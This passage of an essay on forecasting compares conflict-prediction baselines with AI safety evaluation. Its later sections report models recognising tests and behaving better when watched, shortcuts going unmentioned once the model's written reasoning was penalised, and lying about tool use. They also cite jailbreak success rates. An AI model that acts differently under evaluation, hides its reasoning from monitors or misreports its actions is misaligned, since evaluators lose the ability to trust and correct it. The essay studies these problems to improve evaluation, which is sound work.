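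The result also depends on the third criterion. On the ROC curve, the models with only outside variables instead beat those with only past conflicts. One likely reason is that variables such as distance are good at sorting the huge number of pairs that will never fight, which improves the ROC curve, while past conflicts are better at picking out the few pairs at greatest risk.

A theory can lose to this baseline and still be right. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, point out that past conflict probably stands in for many unmeasured factors that have already led to violence. Suppose a border dispute caused fighting in 1990 and again in 1995. If a model already uses the 1990 fighting to predict 1995, it has most of the predictive information the dispute could provide, so adding the dispute as a variable improves the forecast very little, even though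 the dispute caused both conflicts. This matters to someone who wants to explain war, but for someone who claims only to predict it, losing to the baseline is a failure.

HydraNet, a more recent model described in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), supports the general finding. It uses only patterns of past conflict in space and time, while the 2020 version of VIEWS used many more inputs, including protests and geography. HydraNet still had higher average precision, a measure closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve, for all three types of violence tested. But the two systems also learn differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the extra inputs.

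### The VIEWS prediction challenge

In an earlier competition run by the VIEWS team, most entries were less accurate than a rule that always predicted no change in the number of deaths, at least by common measures. The team then organised a second competition with a stricter design, the 2023/24 prediction challenge. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which helps run VIEWS, counted 13 research teams and 23 models at the deadline.

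The teams forecast how many people would die each month, from July 2024 to June 2025, in armed conflicts involving a state. They could make forecasts for every country, for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East (each about 55 kilometres across near the equator), or for both. They received data up to April 2024 and submitted their final forecasts by 23 June, a week before the period began. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from that July, listed the entries, scoring rules and benchmarks so that nobody could change them after seeing the results. The entries ranged from simple summaries of each country's past to a model that drew on more than six million newspaper articles.

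Each forecast was a range of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. A single number would hide what users most need to know. A certain 10 deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths have the same average, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently. The main scoring rule was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, and $y$ is the actual number, then

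$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_0^\infty \big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\, dx$$

The second term, which is 0 below the actual number and 1 at or above it, represents a perfect forecast. Lower scores are better. When a forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual number.

The organisers' benchmark, Conflictology, takes the death counts from a country's last 12 months of data and treats each as equally likely in every month of the forecast period. For the challenge, those were the 12 months up to April 2024. One version for grid cells adds the counts from the eight surrounding cells, which gives 108 values. The benchmark uses no theory of war and no statistical fitting.

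Take an invented country that had no deaths in ten of the last 12 months, 12 deaths in another and 60 in the most recent. Conflictology gives a probability of 10/12 to no deaths, 1/12 to 12 deaths and 1/12 to 60. If the next month is peaceful, its score is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \times 12 + \left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^2 \times 48 \approx 0.67$$

Conflictology scores 48.7 for a month in which 60 people die. If the following year has the same mix of monthly death counts as the last, Conflictology will average 5.3, compared with 6 for a rule that always predicts no deaths and 54 for a rule that repeats the latest month. The last rule does so badly because it predicts one exceptional month's death count for every month of the year.

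Something like this happened with real data. In the journal version of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report how the benchmarks would have scored for countries in earlier years:

| Year | Always zero | Latest month repeated | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
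| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

The first column is also the average number of deaths per country and month, because a forecast of zero misses by exactly that number. Hegre and colleagues attribute the second rule's bad scores after 2020 to unexpected new wars. That can't be the reason in 2023, when deaths averaged 54, because the rule could miss by 679 only by predicting far too many.

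A researcher who had chosen the repeated month as the baseline could therefore have reported that a model won by a wide margin in 2023, when the same model might have only narrowly beaten Conflictology or lost to it. The organisers added Conflictology late, on the advice of the scoring committee, and did not count it in the official scoring because the teams had not known about it from the start. One team, Drauz and Becker, had entered a model based on the same idea from the beginning.

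In February 2025, when at most seven of the 12 months were over, Conflictology, a rule that anyone could apply with a spreadsheet, was ahead of all 13 teams for both countries and grid cells, according to PRIO. Two of the entered models were close behind for countries. One of them moves each country between a few defined states of conflict and draws the number of deaths according to the state. For grid cells, the closest models were those by Mittermaier's team, which combine many decision trees.

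The challenge ended in 2025, according to PRIO's annual project report, *VIEWS-PIN* (2026). Mittermaier and colleagues write that their models ranked first among all contributions for grid cells in VIEWS's evaluation of the forecasts for the future. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so that ranking doesn't establish that their models overtook it. The ranking also doesn't cover the forecasts for countries.

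The teams had also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year. Mittermaier and colleagues compare their main model with a set of benchmarks for those years. The table gives the best benchmark in each year, which is a harder opponent than any single rule because nobody could have known in advance which would do best:

| Year | Tree-based model | Best benchmark | Improvement |
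|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 3.9% |

The model did better every time, but only by a small margin. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that these margins understate its value, because in an average month more than 99 per cent of the cells have no deaths and almost any forecast gets those right. When they looked only at countries and years with some violence, their models clearly outperformed the benchmarks. They also found that the models were better at predicting where violence would occur than when.

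Across the six years, the model's average score had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the number of deaths. An increase from 0.10 in 2019 to 1.13 in 2022 therefore reflects a much deadlier year, not a forecaster who had become eleven times worse. Only a comparison with a baseline on the same months can separate the quality of a forecast from the difficulty of the year.

These earlier years are also weaker evidence than the forecasts for 2024 and 2025, because the teams could look up what had happened. According to the preprint's summary of their entry, Bodentien and Rüter chose how many past months to use for each country by minimising the score "in the test set". This is test-set reuse, which every team could do for the earlier years but not for the period that had not yet happened. The organisers still planned to give the earlier years and the later forecasts roughly equal weight, because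 a single year has few cases and scores vary so much between years.

### Accuracy that peaked in the validation years

A model can pass a fair test on later data and still stop working afterwards. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) described a model that became a standard example of successful forecasting. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, developed it to estimate the risk that a country would have a civil war or a collapse of democracy two years later. The model used only four factors: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The team also tested it out-of-sample on the years 1995 to 2004.

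In *The Future Is a Moving Target*, Drew Bowlsby and colleagues (2020) reassessed the model. They found that its accuracy varied widely over time, peaking in the years used to validate it, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, were not enough to explain the decline. Two other forecasting models, one for nonviolent uprisings and one for armed conflict, had similar problems.

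Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this pattern well. An overfitted model should get worse as soon as it is applied to years outside the data used to set its weights, but this one did best in the years just after those. The validation years may have been easy to predict, or the researchers may have settled on a version of the model that happened to suit those years, since they had the data during development. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. This is drift, a change in the process being predicted that makes a once accurate model less accurate.

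Held-out data from before 2004 cannot reveal a change that came later, but refitting a model to newer data can help it adjust. Cranmer and Desmarais's best models did well in the mid-1980s, became less accurate just after the Cold War and recovered by the late 1990s. Cranmer and Desmarais suggest that the models had by then learned from the new kind of conflict. Drift also makes simple baselines less accurate. In the country-level benchmark, Conflictology, which relies on the previous year's wars and so cannot foresee new ones, had a score 60 per cent better than always predicting zero in 2019. Its score was slightly worse than always predicting zero in 2022, when the fighting in Ethiopia and Ukraine produced most of the largest errors.

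AI evaluation scores can become outdated because developers update their systems and people bring them different work as the systems improve. A score from March measures the March version's performance on tasks like those in the test. By September, the system and the tasks people give it may both have changed, even if no test question has leaked.

### Tasks with a date on them

The simplest way to apply the forecasting test to AI is to use tasks that appeared after a model's training. Naman Jain and colleagues (2024) built LiveCodeBench from programming-contest problems and recorded when each was published, so evaluators can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode that were published since around the model's release. They held out these newer questions and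 compared the model's score on them with its score on older questions from the same site.

Newer problems might also be harder, which is the difficulty that twin benchmarks have. Dates offer a partial solution, because models stop training at different times. Suppose model A's training data end in December and model B's in June, and evaluators compare contest problems from before December with those from January to June. The newer problems are unseen for A but not for B:

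| | Problems before December | Problems from January to June | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Model B | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

B could have seen both sets, so its 6-point fall suggests that the later problems are harder. If they are harder by the same amount for A, the other 9 points of A's fall come from exposure to the older problems. But the comparison needs more than 200 problems in each period, because with 200 the margin of error on those 9 points is about 13 points, assuming independent errors.

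A model may have been trained on material from after the developer's stated cut-off date. For example, pre-training may end in December while post-training continues into spring with newer material.

Questions about the future prevent leaks because no answer exists when the model replies. ForecastBench, by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2024), has language models estimate the probabilities of future events, including some related to armed conflict, and scores the estimates once the outcomes are known. The baselines are forecasts by members of the public and by people with a record of accurate forecasting. This is the political scientists' test in its original form, but it applies directly only to claims about forecasting.

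Using a new task by itself only guards against the model having already seen it. If a developer runs a model on last month's problems and reports 64 per cent, it has made a clean measurement but has not tested a prediction. To do that, it would have to state beforehand what score it expected based on its earlier results.

### Predicting scores on tasks outside the test

Some researchers have tried to make such predictions from scores on other tasks. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, with about a hundred public models that are now far behind the best. They first reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures of ability. Three such measures accounted for nearly all of the variation between models, and the first alone for roughly 80 per cent.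 They then predicted a model's score on a different, more complicated task with the same logistic function that turns a country's risk factors into a probability of war:

$$\hat{s}_m = \Lambda(b + w_1 c_{m1} + w_2 c_{m2} + w_3 c_{m3})$$

Here $c_{m1}$, $c_{m2}$ and $c_{m3}$ are the three abilities of model $m$, and the weights come from fitting the formula to weaker models. On the held-out stronger models, predictions from the ability measures were more accurate than baseline predictions from a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The team also registered predictions for models that had not yet appeared.

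The method needs a new model's results on the standard benchmarks to predict that model's performance on the complicated task. A developer could use it to avoid running an expensive test, but predicting how good next year's model will be would also require forecasting its abilities.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted whether 15 language models would answer individual questions correctly. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as the amount of reasoning or specialist knowledge, and had a language model rate the questions in 63 tasks. They based each prediction on the model's record on other rated questions.

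They tested the predictions on held-out questions, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the fitting. The last two tests are much closer to what an evaluation report needs, because they check whether a result carries over to a different kind of work. The demand ratings did better than predictors based on the text of the questions, including a language model the team had fine-tuned for the purpose, and their advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks. But each language model being predicted had already supplied results for the fitting, so no models were held out. The results therefore give more support to a claim that a known system will succeed at new work than to a claim about its successor.

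### The previous model and general ability

Cranmer and Desmarais's first criterion suggests that these methods should have to beat a baseline that uses only earlier scores on the same kind of task. The nearest equivalent to predicting this year's wars from last year's is predicting a model's score from its predecessor's.

This is a demanding rule because tasks differ in difficulty far more consistently than successive models differ in ability. Suppose a developer's new model scores 80 per cent on a broad benchmark, and the developer suggests that customers can expect about the same. The figures below are invented:

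| Kind of work | Previous model | New model | Error if predicted from the benchmark (80%) | Error if predicted from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 72% | 75% | 5 | 3 |
| Repairing code | 61% | 70% | 10 | 9 |
| Summarising contracts | 85% | 86% | 6 | 1 |
| Translation | 90% | 91% | 11 | 1 |
| Scheduling | 40% | 52% | 28 | 12 |
| Average error | | | 12 | 5.2 |

The benchmark score predicts the customers' results less than half as well as a rule that assumes no progress, even if it is perfectly accurate for the benchmark's own questions. If the previous model had gained 5 points over the one before it, adding 5 points to each of the previous model's scores would reduce the average error to 4.2. To show its benchmark's value, a developer would have to predict better than that, for example by foreseeing that scheduling would improve more than translation.

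Where there is no predecessor, or the claim compares models from different companies, the natural baseline is general ability. Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, as Desai and colleagues found when they ranked 53 models. Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this to place models and benchmarks on one scale. If $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates models, the expected score is

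$$s_{m,b} = \Lambda\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

This formula can predict a model's score on any benchmark that enough other models have been tested on, using one number for each model and no information about what the benchmark measures.

A benchmark can therefore appear to predict real work when it only reflects general ability. Suppose that across many models, scores on a new reasoning test have a correlation of 0.8 with success at office tasks. A developer could present this as strong evidence that the test measures something useful in an office. But suppose also that general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with both. The partial correlation, which measures the association left over once general ability is taken into account, is

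$$\frac{0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.9^2)}} = \frac{-0.01}{0.19} \approx -0.05$$

Once readers know a model's general ability, the reasoning test does essentially nothing to help them predict how well the model does office work. Any other good benchmark would have predicted this about as well. The same calculation applies to safety benchmarks whose results mostly follow capability.

If the test predicts later results less well than this baseline, the developer cannot cite the correlation of 0.8 as support for a claim about reasoning in particular. As with theories of war, this doesn't prove that the test measures nothing real, since reasoning may well be part of what makes a model generally able.

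The result also depends on which models are tested. Across models of very different sizes, general ability varies so much that it dominates every comparison. It varies little among the five best models, so a specialised benchmark has more chance to improve the prediction. A customer choosing between those five needs evidence from models of similar ability, because a formula that correctly predicts that a large model will beat a tiny one doesn't help them choose.

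Such evidence accumulates slowly. A developer that releases three major models a year produces only about six changes from one model to the next in two years, and models built on the same base or with similar data are not independent cases. Cranmer and Desmarais had a comparable problem, with tens of thousands of pairs of countries but only 23 years. They treated each year as a single observation when calculating their margins of error because conflicts within a year are connected. An evaluator who tests one new model on 10,000 questions can estimate its accuracy on such questions very precisely, but has only one case for judging how well the previous model's score would have predicted that accuracy.

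## Safety benchmarks and behaviour in actual use

A developer that releases a model as safe is predicting how it will behave in millions of future conversations. The worst failures may occur once in a million conversations, so a test of ordinary size will usually contain none. Real users have purposes of their own, which test writers can only imitate. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user.

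### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, which would mean up to 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. For $n$ trials without a failure, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

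The figure of 30,000 applies only if the conversations resemble the trials. If all 1,000 trials were requests for dangerous help, and one real conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, the upper bound is about 30 failures in the 10,000 conversations that contain one. The bound does not cover the other conversations. If real attackers are more persistent than the test writers, 30 is too low.

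The trials also have to be independent. If the writers produced the 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound rises to 5.8 per cent. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6 per cent.

Refusals can also reduce the number of usable trials in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to engage with some of the work. A refused task doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged it, so it should not count towards $n$.

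### Four levels of holding out

A random split holds out individual prompts. Evaluators can hold out much more than that, and the claim they can support depends on how much:

| Held out | Example | Success supports the claim that | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Hidden prompts from the same pool as the practice prompts | The model has not merely learned the practice prompts | The pool may lack some kinds of request |
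| New kinds of request | Training covers fraud and weapons, and the test covers stalking | Safe behaviour extends to harms outside the training | Long conversations and tools may change the behaviour |
| New scenarios | Training uses single questions, and the test gives an agent files and email for several hours | Safe behaviour carries over to a different setting | The model may notice that the scenario is staged |
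| Real use | The developer forecasts a failure rate, then measures it after release | The forecast was right for those users in that period | Rarer failures, and later changes in use |

Success on new prompts is weak evidence of success in new scenarios. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works unattended for long periods, then built new tests from the failures. It argues that a test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It found that models which improved on the new tests behaved more safely in production. This supports using the tests to guide repairs, but a test built from known failures can't estimate how often the model will fail.

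### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, holds out new prompts on a large scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of its safety benchmark for chatbots, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons has kept revising the benchmark, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites version 1.4 of the standard.

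The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can request, and 12,000 hidden prompts, which determine the official grade. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, so neither should be harder than the other. A model trained on the practice prompts should therefore score lower on the hidden ones. With the newly written counterpart to TruthfulQA, by contrast, a lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the hidden set to check for overfitting.

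The practice and hidden sets may not be fully separate. The companies that supplied the prompts could write some as variants of a single prompt, and a random draw can put one variant in the practice set and another in the hidden set. A model that learned the first might then handle the second without handling new requests any better.

A group of AI models judges each response, and the share of responses that violate the standard determines the grade. "Excellent" requires a share of at most 0.1 per cent, or 12 responses in 12,000. The other grades compare the system with a reference, which is the worse of the scores of the two best small models with openly available weights. "Very Good" requires a violation rate of at most half the reference's. If the reference violated the standard in 4 per cent of its responses, a system could earn "Very Good" with 240 violations in 12,000 responses.

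The grade for each hazard rests on 1,000 prompts. A system can get "Excellent" for self-harm with one violation in 1,000, but the 95 per cent upper bound on its true violation rate is nearly 0.5 per cent. Errors by the judges add to the uncertainty. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe responses. If they flagged only one safe response in 1,000, a perfect system would average 12 flags over 12,000 prompts and get "Excellent" only about half the time.

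AILuminate supports few claims beyond how a model responds to new prompts of the same kind. Each test consists of one artificial prompt and one reply, and the imagined users either ask directly or try basic tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert attacker would get unsafe replies far more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that kept revising its prompts according to what worked. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps.

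MLCommons forbids developers to tune a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and the system they advertise must be the one they submitted. It can permanently ban developers who break the rules. It also keeps the judging models secret, since a developer could otherwise use them to filter a system's replies and get a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of AILuminate's 2024 predecessor had found problems that would give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on AILuminate to fix those problems, and more were found over the following months.

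### Forecasting failures from near misses

A safety test with no failures does not show which safe replies may have been close to unsafe. A model that refuses a request once might still comply one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

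For each query they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assumed that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimated $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in a small test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 succeeds one time in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest query in 10,000 will succeed about one time in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in 60. The developer could see this coming even if every reply in the test had been safe.

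The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

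The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. But many of these probabilities were tiny, and confusing one in a billion with one in a million makes little difference in a deployment of 90,000 queries.

A small risk per query can become a large risk over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk, again more accurately than the bell-curve method did.

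All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt or people start using a model for something new. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while 10 million conversations is 10,000 times more than 1,000 trials. In terms of the four levels, the method extends a result to many more new prompts.

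### OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict directly how models will behave in actual use. In December 2025 three of its researchers proposed building evaluations from production conversations by removing an existing model's last reply and having the new model write it instead. In a larger study published in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the rates of misbehaviour in such simulations with the rates after release.

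The main test concerned GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, and counted the failures in its replies. It registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. So the forecasts in the main analysis were blind to the results, but they did not predate the release. Here are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

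| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series, including forecasts that the team reconstructed for earlier models. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

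The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest baseline, which predicts that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log loss was slightly worse. The simulation had the better average until the team corrected a copying error in one category, fabricated facts, where the baseline's figure had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7. The difference was not statistically significant before or after the correction.

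Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the baseline in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody could have identified the 11 categories before the release, and selecting them afterwards puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because it predicts no change and is therefore certain to be wrong by at least that factor in each of them.

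The simulation's advantage over OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, is better supported. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content, while the existing tests correctly predicted 7. Of all 27 changes, the simulation got 20 right and the existing tests 16.

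The team also looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed. The biggest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation software and the real product. Without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of conversations apparently changed little between releases, but it may change more for a model whose new abilities attract new uses.

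"Real use" in this study means ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. That leaves out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. Another OpenAI model did the counting before and after the release. If it consistently missed some kind of deception, the forecast and the observed rate could match exactly and both be too low.

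OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million, so OpenAI treats the method as an addition to deliberate attacks on the model.

Outsiders can do something similar with public data. The team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more about 64 per cent of the time.

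### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions as coming from tests or from real use. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

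Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast with GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9 per cent of records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

Both experiments asked the model directly whether it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while working on a task. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed.

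Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has a large effect on behaviour. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. When Anthropic then suppressed some of the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This would be expected if awareness had been improving its behaviour, but making a model less alert to suspicious content might also make it less careful in general. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that changing such signals affected safety, but the effect differed between models.

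A study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which Bharadwaj summarises, found that newer open-weight models more often produce remarks that they are being tested, and that these remarks inflate their safety scores. A correlation like this is hard to interpret, because an obviously dangerous request may cause both the remark and the refusal. Knecht and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting such remarks into models' reasoning or removing them. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), these changes had little effect on behaviour.

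Opposite effects may partly cancel out in such averages. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks about a test of ability from remarks about a test of limits. The model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks were about a test of its ability to follow instructions than when they were about a test of its limits.

A model may also still recognise a test after its remarks about testing are suppressed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add more type hints, a kind of label in computer code, when a task looked like a test. They then suppressed every remark about testing that they could detect. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. Because this behaviour was trained in, the result doesn't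 show that ordinary models have it, but it does show that a model's silence about testing is poor evidence that the behaviour is absent.

Ordinary models seem to recognise tests without mentioning them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found internal activity that showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. The same method also showed awareness in about 4 per cent of cases in real use, so a result just above 5 per cent is little evidence that the model recognised a test.

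Evaluators already treat models' awareness of being tested as a practical problem, although nobody has shown that it makes most safety scores badly wrong. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because its frequent mentions of being tested would have made the results unreliable.

### Why new questions do not cure evaluation awareness

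A new question protects against a model that has memorised the old one. It offers no protection against a model that recognises the format. Suppose a model would give safe replies to a share $u$ of some kind of request from real users. Recognising a test raises its score by $a$, and exposure to the old prompts raises it by a further $o$. The scores on old and new test prompts are then

$$s_{\text{old}} = u + a + o, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = u + a$$

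The two scores differ by $o$, so comparing them does not measure $a$. If a model replies safely 90 per cent of the time in use, 97 per cent when it recognises a test and 99 per cent on test prompts it has trained on, new prompts will lower its score by 2 points, to 97 per cent. An evaluator might mistake that for the rate in use.

A new test that closely matches an old one makes this worse, because its questions are as easy to recognise as the originals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. A model can apply such general knowledge to unpublished questions.

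Political scientists never had to separate $u$ from $a$, because including a country in the test set does not make it more peaceful.

A more promising approach is to make the test look like ordinary use. *StealthEval* uses a language model to rewrite test prompts in a more natural style, then measures how behaviour changes. The rewriting may also change the task in a prompt, which would alter the replies for reasons unrelated to style.

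OpenAI's simulations avoid this by keeping the users' own words. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seems depends partly on which model wrote it, and the effect remained when they regenerated up to nine of the last messages. Simulations run before a release, when developers need them, may therefore look less natural than these did.

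Agents are harder to test this way, because their actions can change files or send messages. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of real tool responses. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without these aids the figure was 11.6 per cent.

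### When training changes what a measure means

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating, which works only while the model writes down what it is doing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

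Before the penalty, counting the shortcuts the model openly discussed gave a fair idea of how often it took shortcuts. Afterwards the count also depended on how readily the model wrote about them, so the 61 per cent fall overstated the improvement. New tasks would not have exposed this, because an evaluator who counted shortcuts in the same way would probably have found a similar fall and concluded that the improvement generalised.

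Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same risk applies to OpenAI's forecasts, because its graders read the reasoning to detect deception. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. To notice such a change, an evaluator needs a measure that training has not targeted, such as checking the finished work directly for shortcuts.

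### Safety scores that follow general capability

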